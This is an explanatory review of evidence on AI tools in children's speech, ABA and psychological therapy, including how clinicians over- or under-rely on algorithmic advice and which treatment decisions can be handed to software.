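Agreement on individual sounds was much less even. On the first test, the software differed from the therapists on about 4% of the consonants they heard as correct, but on 30% (236 of 790) of those they heard as wrong. The most common disagreement was the software marking a sound as correct when the child had made an error. For example, it often failed to detect that a child had left out the "l" in the Korean word for strawberry.

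Both results can be true because a percentage doesn't show which sounds were misjudged. Suppose a girl attempts 70 consonants and gets 20 wrong, scoring 71%. The software marks two of her correct sounds as wrong and four of her incorrect ones as right, which gives her 74%. The scores are close, but the software's transcript has six mistakes. Her therapist uses the pattern of errors to choose what to treat, and if the four missed errors were all dropped "l" sounds, the transcript would not show that pattern. High agreement is also easier to reach when children's scores vary widely, as they did here, because differences of a few points barely change how the children rank.

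Small scoring differences also affected how severe the children's difficulties appeared. The first test has norms for 27 of the 30 children. The therapists scored 23 of those 27 more than one standard deviation below the average for their age, while the software scored 20 that low. A service that used this cut-off to decide who gets therapy would have treated three fewer of these children if it had relied on the software's scores.

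Therapists disagree with each other too. In a sample of the recordings, the two therapists agreed on 95% of all sounds on one test and 93.8% on the other. The software did only slightly worse, agreeing with their settled transcript on about 91% of sounds on both tests. Earlier research suggests that therapists also find wrong sounds harder to transcribe than right ones, so some of the 30% may reflect doubtful human judgements. Kim and colleagues call for a study comparing the pattern of disagreement between therapists with the pattern between therapists and the software.

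The conditions favoured the software because the children said each word at least twice, the researchers kept the best recording, and the model had trained on words from the same two tests. The study also excluded children whose speech was too unclear to transcribe accurately and autistic children who could not take part effectively. The boy in the earlier example, whom strangers struggle to understand, might not have qualified, so the results are little evidence of how accurate the software would be for him. They do support using it with a child who has milder errors, to produce a first transcript that a therapist then checks against the recording, particularly where the software reports no error.

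### Software that guides a procedure

Some tasks have a correct method that anyone can look up. Before teaching a child with a developmental disability, a therapist may run a preference assessment to find out which toys or snacks will work as rewards. She sets out five items, asks the child to pick one, lets him have it for 30 seconds, then removes it and asks him to pick from the rest until none are left. After three rounds, she calculates a ranking. The procedure is useful because parents' and teachers' guesses about what a child likes are often unreliable, but many professionals skip it for lack of time.

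In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence on the Efficacy of Preference Assessments*, Griffen, Lorah and colleagues (2024) asked five speech therapy students to run this procedure with written instructions and with a tablet app called GAINS. None had done a preference assessment before. The app gave step-by-step instructions and calculated the ranking.

| | With the app | With pen and paper |
|---|---|---|
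| Steps carried out correctly | 94% | 84% |
| Sessions with a scoring error | 0 of 35 | 16 of 35 |
| Average time | 12 min 53 s | 19 min 13 s |

One student scored all her pen-and-paper sessions wrongly. A wrong ranking can change the treatment, because the therapist then teaches with a reward that the child doesn't much want.

The study compared beginners who had software with beginners who had a sheet of instructions, so it doesn't show that the app beats an experienced therapist. In most sessions an adult played the child from a script. The only real children were two typically developing boys, aged four and five, who took part at the start and end of the study. A child who throws the toys or walks away would be a harder test of the app. Still, software reliably applies fixed rules and adds up results, and a clinic gives up little clinical judgement by handing over that work. The therapist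 still chooses the five items and has to notice if the child grabs whatever is nearest.

### Movement scores and the missing test in other clinics

Much of the research on measuring children's progress in rehabilitation concerns movement. Naghdi, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence for outcome assessment in pediatric rehabilitation*, found 51 studies, of which 30 involved children with cerebral palsy and 16 measured how children walk. The most accurate model, at 97%, detects whether a child's foot is on the ground or swinging. The best model for sorting children by how well they can get about, from walking in the community to not walking at all, was 83% accurate. When deciding what to do next, a physiotherapist needs to know how well a child can get about far more often than whether the child's foot is on the ground.

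Most of these tools were at an early or preclinical stage, and very few had reached routine care. No study used a system that adjusted treatment in real time based on its own measurements. Naghdi and colleagues warn that many studies tested their models on limited data from the same source as the training data, which can inflate accuracy.

A model can learn features of one clinic that are unrelated to the child. If a hospital films its most disabled patients in a room with a blue mat, the software may associate the mat with disability. It will then score well on new patients at that hospital but fail at another. External validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from elsewhere, exposes such errors.

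None of the four children's systems examined closely here (the Korean speech model, GAINS and two models for planning ABA) has passed such a test in its published study. Naghdi and colleagues list missing external validation among the common weaknesses of the 51 studies in their review. Mental health research has the same problem. *Implementing Precision Psychiatry*, a review of work up to 2019, found 584 studies of models that predict an individual's diagnosis, prognosis or response to treatment. Only 27 (4.6%) included external validation, and one considered putting its model into practice. In *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, Burghoorn, Booij and colleagues (2024) still described such testing as rare for mood, anxiety and psychotic disorders.

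Sgandurra, Kalkantzi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for developing a personalised functional profile*, plan a larger study of 250 children with cerebral palsy affecting one side of the body and 250 typically developing children, at centres in Italy, Spain, Belgium and Georgia. They will use clinical tests, brain scans and wrist sensors to build a tool that helps clinicians plan arm and hand therapy. Including four countries should make the tool less dependent on one clinic's practices. But the researchers will assess each child only once, so the study can describe children's current abilities but not show which therapy would help them later.

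### Two models that plan ABA

The earlier of the two ABA models chooses goals. Kohli, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder*, worked with 29 autistic children in India, aged two to six, whose parents delivered the therapy at home with weekly online guidance. One of their methods describes each child by a list of numbers: age, sex and scores on two assessments. It then calculates how similar two children are from the angle between their lists, using the formula

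similarity = (P₁ · P₂) / (‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖)

where P₁ and P₂ are the two lists. The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by their lengths, so that two lists in the same proportions score 1. For a new child, the program finds the three most similar children and suggests their goals. A second method, borrowed from online shopping, looks for patterns across all the children's goals and progress.

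Both methods matched 82% to 84% of the plans that the therapists had written. Over six months, the children mastered 90% of the goals recommended by the first method and 58% of those recommended by the second. These results don't show that the software's plans benefit children, because no child followed one. The researchers looked back at therapy that had already happened, so a child could show mastery only of goals he had worked on. A program can also raise its mastery rate by suggesting easy goals.

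The second model, described in *Machine learning determination of applied behavioral analysis treatment plan type* (Maharjan, Garikipati and colleagues, 2023), recommends either "focused" ABA, at about 10 to 20 hours a week, or "comprehensive" ABA, at 20 to 40. The researchers used the intake forms of 359 patients aged 1 to 50, with an average age of six. They trained the model on 288 patients and tested it on the other 71.

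The model placed 57 of the 71 patients (80%) in the same group as their actual treatment. A program that always answered "focused" would have scored 73%, only seven percentage points lower, because 52 of the patients had focused treatment. That program would have missed all 19 patients on comprehensive plans, while the model identified 15 of them. The model also recommended comprehensive treatment, which takes more hours, for ten patients who had received focused treatment, so 40% of its comprehensive recommendations disagreed with the record.

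Maharjan and colleagues report that the model outperformed the "standard of care", a formula they had built themselves from the profession's guidelines. They did not compare the model with behaviour analysts, and the study could not have shown that it was more accurate than them, because the analysts' own prescriptions were used as the correct answers.

The authors treat the ten errors towards more hours as the safer kind, reasoning that extra treatment would not reduce the benefit of ABA. But ten more hours a week could do serious harm to the boy who hides under his bed before each session, and the authors themselves describe the cost and strain for families in their introduction and write that many patients do well with less. All the authors worked for Forta, which treated the patients. Because a company that provides ABA has an interest in how many hours a program recommends, a buyer should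 ask who chose the balance between the two kinds of error.

### Why copied labels can't show what helps

A model trained on examples learns to reproduce their labels, the answers attached to them. The label was the therapist's own plan in the goals model, and the weekly hours that a behaviour analyst had prescribed and an insurer had authorised in the hours model. Neither label was a measure of whether the child got better.

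If every behaviour analyst in a region learned on the same course to prescribe 30 hours for children who can't bathe themselves, a model trained on their records would learn that rule. It would score close to 100% whether or not the 30 hours helped. In the actual hours model, bathing ability was the most important feature, followed by age and past hours of ABA. Patients with more past hours were more likely to get a recommendation for the comprehensive plan, so an early decision to prescribe many hours can become a reason to keep prescribing them.

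Insurance decisions enter the model in the same way. If an analyst thinks a girl needs 25 hours but the insurer authorises only 15, the record shows a "focused" case. The model then learns the insurer's limit as if it were a clinical judgement, and another clinic may later read its output as advice about what a child needs.

Copying therapists has some value. Maharjan and colleagues call the choice of hours subjective and inconsistent, and different analysts had prescribed for different patients. A model averages over many decisions, so it may be more consistent than any one analyst, and a newly qualified analyst could use it to see that her plan is unusual. But averaging doesn't remove errors that therapists share, so if they all tend to prescribe too many hours, the model will too.

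Kohli and colleagues acknowledge that a clinical system should aim to improve patients' outcomes, while this kind of training aims to match prescriptions. Algorithms have improved greatly since 2022 and 2023, but a better algorithm trained on the same labels would only match those prescriptions more closely.

Replacing the labels with outcomes is difficult. Children with the greatest difficulties often get the most hours and may progress most slowly, so a model that compared only hours with progress could make therapy appear to hold children back. Researchers would need to assign similar children to different hours at random, or at least adjust carefully for how the children differed at the start. They would also have to decide what counts as progress. A count of mastered skills, for example, would not include a child's distress, which would have to be measured separately.

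Until such studies exist, a clinic can use a model of this kind to ask what therapists usually do for similar children, but it shouldn't take the answer as evidence of what a particular child needs.

### AI and human therapists in text-based therapy

The most striking result in favour of AI comes from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits through structured exercises. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a randomised, double-blind study. The researchers work on a product of the company Limbic, and the figures come from the company's summary. The study gave 227 people a live text session with a plain language model, the same kind of model with Limbic's software added, or a licensed CBT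 therapist. The software detects emotions and safety concerns in what the person writes, guides the session through the usual stages of CBT and revises the model's replies before the person sees them.

Twenty-two expert clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts on a standard scale of CBT skill, without knowing who or what had led each session. The Limbic system scored higher than the human therapists on every aspect of competence, including empathy and avoiding harm. It also scored 43% higher than the plain language models. The participants rated the system and the human therapists about equally.

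This is good evidence that software can conduct a text session that experts consider excellent CBT. General chatbots without such additions do less well. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) compared a language model with peer counsellors, who are not licensed therapists, when both used the same CBT manual. The model could give better single replies but was weaker at leading a whole session. Similarly, Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports on another study in which a chatbot managed basic therapeutic conversations but applied specific techniques inconsistently.

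The Limbic comparison included only six therapists and 26 sessions with them, according to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*. Six therapists are too few to represent the profession, and they worked by text, so they couldn't use voice or facial expression. Expert raters judged the quality of the sessions, not whether the person recovered.

Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of its app. Of the users with the most exposure to the added software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. But Limbic did not randomly assign users to more or less exposure, and people who complete more structured sessions may be more motivated or less ill. Some users were also seeing a human therapist through England's National Health Service, so their recovery can't be attributed to the app alone.

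All participants in the randomised study were adults. A 16-year-old with mild anxiety who writes fluently may not be very different from them, and a trial with adolescents would be a reasonable next step. A six-year-old can't do therapy by text. His psychologist may learn more from how he arranges toy figures than from anything he says, and she may spend much of her time coaching his parents while they play with him. Emora Health, which provides mental health care to children, suggests that AI could take over structured exercises for older children, freeing therapists for this kind of work.

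The company also points out that more than 60% of young people with a diagnosable mental health condition receive no treatment. For a teenager with no therapist, the software should be compared with months of waiting, and it could be better than waiting even if it were worse than a good therapist. A study could test this by randomly assigning teenagers on a waiting list to either the supervised software or the usual wait, then measuring their symptoms and any harm months later.

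## How clinicians' judgement changes when they see an algorithm's advice

In most clinics, the therapist will read the software's output and then decide, so the child's care depends on how accurate she is after seeing the advice. Neither her accuracy without the software nor the software's own accuracy predicts this well. She may accept wrong advice, which is over-reliance, or reject correct advice, which is under-reliance, and the same therapist can do both.

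### Autism referrals with and without a tool

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, ran the experiment closest to children's therapy. They gave each of 21 clinicians, from medical students to practising paediatricians, the notes of four real children and asked whether they would refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four, the clinicians also had a tool called ADIS, which underlines sentences that match the official criteria for autism, counts them and suggests a diagnosis. The researchers chose the cases so that ADIS was wrong about two of the eight children in the study, and didn't tell the clinicians which two.

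The clinicians made the right decision 24 times out of 42 (57%) with the tool and 28 times out of 42 (67%) without it. A gap of four decisions could easily be due to chance. The most alarming figure in the paper is that trainees were right 0% of the time when ADIS was wrong. Readers can work out the counts behind that figure from the published percentages and totals.

| | ADIS wrong | ADIS right | No ADIS |
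|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 13 of 20 |
| Fully trained clinicians | 4 of 6 | 9 of 16 | 15 of 22 |
| All | 4 of 10 | 20 of 32 | 28 of 42 |

The 0% comes from four trainees who made one decision each. If trainees in general were right half the time when the tool was wrong, all four would still be wrong in one of every 16 such experiments. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, running from 0% to 60% for the trainees and from 22% to 96% for the trained clinicians. Leroy and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in how the two groups responded to right and wrong suggestions (p = 0.031), but they used a test meant for continuous measurements, which is unreliable when one group consists of four identical yes-or-no answers.

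One of the two cases was also flawed because its notes mistakenly kept a sentence stating that the child, whom the researchers called River, had autism. ADIS suggested that River did not have it. Two of the six clinicians who saw that suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without the tool. Among fully trained clinicians, two of four were right with the wrong suggestion and neither of two was right without it. These results are not good evidence that wrong advice helps experts, and the trainees' 0% should be treated with similar caution.

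The study supports the claim that some trainees will accept a wrong suggestion about a child even when the evidence against it is on the screen. It doesn't show how often this happens in clinics, and it doesn't rule out the same error among qualified staff.

The results on confidence are based on more decisions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the clinicians' average confidence was 1.33 with the tool and 1.09 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. With the tool, they were about as confident when it was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31). A supervisor who rechecks only the decisions a trainee feels unsure about would therefore probably miss many of the tool's errors.

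### Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants

An older and much larger experiment found both kinds of mistake in the same group of people. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, recruited 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose an antidepressant for an invented adult patient in each of 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no advice, and twelve included a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. Five experts had already rated every drug for every patient as a best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The researchers made two-thirds of the recommendations best choices and one-third worst choices, so the simulated system alone would have averaged 0.667.

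| What the clinicians saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| A right recommendation | 0.384 |
| A wrong recommendation | 0.299 |
| A wrong recommendation with a feature-based explanation | 0.262 |

The fall from 0.357 to 0.299 shows over-reliance, because wrong advice led some clinicians to choose worse drugs than they would have chosen alone. The score of 0.384 with right advice shows under-reliance, because clinicians who accepted every right recommendation would have scored 1 in those scenarios. The group's small improvement over its score with no advice was not statistically significant. The clinicians would have nearly doubled their score by accepting every recommendation, including the wrong ones.

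Right advice raised the clinicians' average score by 0.027 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.058, but right advice appeared twice as often, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Across all the scenarios with advice, the clinicians scored 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. A clinic that compared only those two averages would conclude that the software made no difference and would miss the harm from the wrong recommendations.

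The gap between the clinicians and the system is partly artificial, because the researchers decided in advance how often the system would be right. Psychiatrists can also reasonably disagree about the best drug. Because the researchers said that each recommendation came from a different model, the clinicians could not learn how far to trust any one model.

Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning were more sceptical of the algorithm's advice. Those who knew nothing about machine learning made the recommended choice 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Yet the more familiar clinicians tended to choose worse drugs and feel more confident about them. A clinician who rejects nearly all advice avoids the bad advice but also misses the good advice, which was twice as common in this experiment.

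### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Researchers need to know what each clinician thought before seeing the advice to measure the two kinds of mistake separately. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". The dermatologists then saw an AI rating for each image and could change their answer. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, and the researchers had made it wrong on five of the images.

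The results give two rates:

- over-reliance = right answers abandoned for wrong advice ÷ all right answers that met wrong advice = 82 ÷ 569 = 14%
- under-reliance = wrong answers kept despite right advice ÷ all wrong answers that met right advice = 1,245 ÷ 1,384 = 90%

The dermatologists missed about 15 useful corrections from the AI for every time it misled them. Their accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%, while the AI was right on 79% of the images. This is strong evidence that clinicians don't simply follow software's advice.

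The method probably exaggerates how stubborn the dermatologists were, though. A dermatologist who raised her rating of a malignant lesion from 30 to 45 had moved closer to the right answer, but the researchers still counted her as wrong because she had not passed 60. The dermatologists also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which this order made student teachers less susceptible to misleading advice.

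Right advice raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about three percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about seven. From two such figures, a clinic can work out how often advice can be wrong before it does more harm than good on average:

break-even error rate = gain from right advice ÷ (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

In both experiments, advice would help on average if less than roughly a third of it was wrong. The break-even share of wrong advice is 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%, for the dermatologists and 0.027 ÷ (0.027 + 0.058), or about 32%, for the antidepressant study.

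This formula is only a rough guide. The gain from correct advice about antidepressants may be due to chance, and clinicians who rarely see an error may follow the next one more readily. The formula also counts all mistakes equally, although missing a girl's deterioration is worse than giving her an unnecessary extra assessment. A system's average accuracy can also hide poor results for some groups. For example, a speech program that is wrong about 10% of all children could be wrong about half of those whose speech is hardest to understand.

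### Physicians trained to question AI

Training clinicians in AI is an obvious way to guard against over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT if they wished. Half of the physicians got unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

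Physicians who were offered unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of the physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

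These averages understate the effect of a single error, because three of the six cases in the second group had no error. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap on the other three would be about 23 points.

The trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The trial therefore doesn't show that training is useless. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from good advice raising one group's scores rather than bad advice lowering the other's. Still, a clinic whose only safeguard is a training course has little evidence that this is enough.

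### Failing to learn from the results

Experience with an AI's mistakes may not be enough to teach clinicians which advice to reject. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. After each case, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted these less on average, and they rejected 16% of the right ones. Most of the participants were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses alone, so clinicians working within their own field may accept fewer wrong recommendations.

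In real practice, clinicians have to work out from their patients' outcomes when the software is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians are bad at this. In its first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

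The labels were meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The drug's effectiveness is the difference between those two rates, so the correct rating for both groups was 50 out of 100. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second.

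The physicians followed the labels, which produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. A physician who treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the other 30 would see about 19 recover in the first group and about 14 in the second. The first group would do better only because she had treated more of it. She would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group to discover this, but she would have left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

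In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The 118 physicians still gave the drug more often to the "highly sensitive" patients, and they rated its effectiveness at 68 for that group and 47 for the other.

These tasks were artificial. Real physicians know far more about a patient than a label, and Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have assumed someone had already validated the system. But the physicians also had advantages they would not have in real practice, because they saw 60 clear outcomes in a row with no delay.

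### Psychologists and advice they already agree with

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) showed mental health professionals and psychology students recommendations from a mock AI system for assessing patients and deciding how urgently they need care. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who reported more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement.

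Clinicians' tendency to keep their own judgement when an algorithm disagrees is reassuring if they are right. A psychologist who has correctly recognised a girl's depression is unlikely to drop the diagnosis because a program rates the girl as low-risk. But if the psychologist is wrong and the program is right, the same tendency leads her to reject the correction. If both are wrong in the same way, she becomes more confident in the mistake. This is a particular danger with a model trained to copy therapists' past decisions, such as the ABA hours model, because it will tend to repeat their common mistakes.

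### What makes over-reliance more or less likely

Advice from AI often helps clinicians. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 87 that compared clinicians working with and without AI, 76 had better results with AI. Most of the 140 studies concerned diagnosis, and many took place under controlled conditions. Only 26 dealt with choosing or planning treatment, and four of those measured what happened to patients. How much the advice helps or harms depends on who gets it and how easily they can check it.

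In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less often than inexperienced ones, but still often. The 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

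*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a newer study from October 2026, reports a similar result in breast imaging. Radiology residents chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate of cancer risk fitted the images, and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Residents early in their training were significantly less accurate when the estimate was wrong, while advanced residents' accuracy stayed about the same. The autism study also fits this pattern, but its counts are too small to add much evidence.

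More experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI, even when it was right. A senior therapist is therefore a good person to catch a program's mistakes, but may not benefit much from its warnings.

A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot again. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, also in Sánchez's review, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A chatbot's diagnosis is harder to check, because the physician has to repeat most of the reasoning. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on complex cases and those without scored 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, but that doesn't make their advice easier to check.

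Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI helped in the first trial and not in the second, but nobody has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, a speech therapist can safely use a program that flags a doubtful "k" sound, because she can replay the recording in two seconds. A behaviour analyst can't check a recommendation of 20 hours of ABA a week that quickly. She would have to assess the boy again, and if she has time to do that, she needs the recommendation less.

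Clinicians also over-rely on software when it flags nothing. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from England's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases with an unusually high share of AI errors. But such omissions are a serious concern in speech therapy, because the Korean speech model's most common disagreement with therapists was to mark a child's error as correct. A therapist who listens again only to the sounds the software flags would miss those errors.

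In the antidepressant study, none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from wrong advice. Clinicians scored 0.298 when they saw wrong advice with no explanation. They scored 0.262, the lowest result in the study, when the wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation, which listed four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to the recommendation. They scored 0.327 when it came with experts' rules of thumb, such as choosing a sedating drug for a patient who can't sleep. Only the feature-based result was significantly worse than working without advice, so the ranking of the formats is uncertain.

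A list of true facts about the patient can make a recommendation look well founded even if the facts don't support it. For example, a program might recommend more hours of ABA for a boy "because of his age, his language score and his past hours". Even if all three facts are correct, they don't show that more hours would help him.

The wider evidence is mixed. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, these features made the output easier to interpret and improved accuracy, while 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led to over-reliance. ADIS underlined the sentences behind its suggestion, but all four trainees still made mistakes when using it.

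Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, which may make their errors more persuasive. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) offers indirect evidence from education. It compared how tutors and members of the public judged tutoring sessions when both groups had AI help. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. When it gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Fluent reasoning may have reduced the tutors' advantage, although the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equal.

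In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss wrong advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. So a trusted colleague's bad suggestion may be as dangerous as a program's in any one case, but a program can repeat the same mistake in every clinic that uses it.

**Workload.** Tired or hurried clinicians are less able to check an algorithm's advice, so over-reliance ought to rise with workload. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier research that links over-reliance to mentally demanding settings. The newer experiments add little evidence. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no limit, but the two groups also saw different cases, so any difference between them could come from the cases. Clinics should still be cautious about using the time that software saves to add more children to each therapist's list, because therapists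 need time to check the software's advice.

### Which findings carry over to therapists who treat children

No known experiment has tested how qualified therapists make treatment decisions about children when given right and wrong AI advice. Most of the evidence in the literature for therapists comes from medicine. For example, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, illustrates automation bias with a trial of physicians.

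SupportPrim is a Norwegian system that recommends treatment for muscle and joint pain by finding similar past patients who recovered well. Two studies have examined its use by physiotherapists, but neither tested what a physiotherapist does when its recommendation is wrong. In *Acceptance and use of a clinical decision support system*, four physiotherapists and 12 patients found it acceptable and useful for preparing and exploring options. In *Decision support in the management of musculoskeletal disorders*, Klevanger, Bones and colleagues (2026) later explored how it influences physiotherapists' and patients' decisions.

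*Helping or Homogenizing?* (Zastudil, Holyfield and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, with 16 trainee speech therapists in the United States. The students made communication displays for invented autistic children who speak little. Each display was a photograph with "hotspots" that play a spoken word when the child touches them. One child was a seven-year-old who says about ten words and loves vehicles and playing with his sister Cara. Each student made two displays with a standard app and two with a prototype that used a language model to suggest hotspots. The model received the photograph but no information about the child.

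With the prototype, the students worked faster (a median of 63.5 seconds per display instead of 77) and felt more confident. They used 118 of its 178 suggestions, often without changing them. More of their hotspots were single words, which suits a child at this stage. But the displays became more crowded, with a median of five hotspots instead of three, and the share with the recommended two to four fell from about 60% to 41%. The share of hotspots about the people, activities or social interactions in the scene fell from 96% to 85%. Different students' displays also became more alike, and the boy might get the word "girl" from a photograph that could have been used to teach him to say "Cara".

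The students often left the software's suggestions unchanged, which Zastudil and colleagues describe as over-reliance. The evidence is weaker than in the medical experiments, because the researchers planted no errors and no child used the displays. The suggestions that students accepted may have been good. Still, it was the students' job to personalise them, because they knew about each child's interests and the software didn't.

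Qualified therapists very probably also tend to over-rely on an algorithm's advice. Psychiatrists, radiologists, general physicians and nurses have all done so, and there is no obvious reason why a degree in physiotherapy or speech therapy would prevent it. The exact percentages from these experiments don't apply to therapists' practice, because between about a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong, far more than a clinic would knowingly tolerate, and no real patient would have suffered from a mistake.

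The failure to learn from results may be worse in children's therapy than in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues. Children often improve as they grow, with or without treatment, just as 70% of the patients recovered without the useless drug. Suppose a program labels a three-year-old girl as likely to respond well to intensive ABA, and she gets 30 hours a week. A year later she has many more words, and her behaviour analyst concludes that the program was right. But the analyst doesn't know how many words the girl would have learned with ten hours a week. The analyst also sees only one result a year for each child, while the physicians in the experiments saw 60 results in a single session.

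It is less clear that the physicians' difficulty with written cases applies to therapists. The physicians knew their patients only from a page, while a therapist who has worked with a boy for six months has seen him tired, bored and proud of himself, so she has much more evidence with which to resist a bad recommendation. The supervisor who kept the boy at 20 hours of ABA a week had only the boy's notes to read, much like the clinicians in the autism study. If a clinic gives final approval to someone who has never met the child, that person will probably be easier to mislead than the child's own therapist.

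Child therapists will probably also give an algorithm's advice too little weight, which matters most for warnings that a child is getting worse. The therapists in the study by Hannan and colleagues expected only three of 550 clients to deteriorate, so nearly every correct warning would have contradicted what they believed. Psychologists tend to distrust advice that contradicts their beliefs, and the dermatologists accepted only one useful correction in ten. A service could buy an early-warning system that identifies most of the children who are getting worse, and their therapists could still explain the warnings away.

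## Dividing decisions between therapist and system

Therapists sometimes accept an algorithm's bad advice and often explain away its good warnings, so giving them the final say on everything won't improve every decision. It also delays any benefit to the child until someone has read each output. A clinic therefore has to consider each decision in a child's therapy separately and determine whether the therapist must make it herself or can let the software act within limits she has set. Where the law is stricter than clinical reasons would require, as in Nevada, the clinic has to follow the law.

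### What makes a decision safe to hand over

Treating one boy can involve deciding which word his speech game shows him next and how many hours of ABA he gets each week.

Choosing the wrong next word does little harm and is easy to undo. If the game moves a child from "key" to "kite" too early, he says "kite" wrongly and the game goes back to "key". Too many hours of ABA can exhaust him and take up months of afternoons when he would have played, and that time can't be recovered.

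A wrong number of hours is also harder to notice than a wrong word, which shows up within seconds. It may show only as a slow change in the child's mood, which his parents could put down to a new nursery or a bad winter.

The software has most of the information needed to choose a word for a boy to practise, since it has processed his last 20 attempts. It has much less of the information needed to decide how many hours of therapy he should have. His therapist knows that he hides under the bed before sessions, that his mother has gone back to work and that his sister gets no attention on therapy days. The software shouldn't make a decision by itself if a missing fact could change the answer, however accurate it is on the facts it has.

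The number of therapy hours also depends on what the family values. Two couples with very similar sons could reasonably choose differently between faster progress in speech and free afternoons with cousins. A program might one day predict how much a child's speech would improve with each choice, but the parents would still have to decide how much that improvement mattered to them.

Finally, the clinic should compare how well the therapist and the software perform, and consider how much harm a mistake would do. If a program chose the right word 85% of the time, its mistakes would cause a few minutes of frustration a week. If a program chose the right number of therapy hours 95% of the time, one child in 20 would still get the wrong number, perhaps for a year. A clinic can therefore accept a less accurate program for choosing words than for setting therapy hours.

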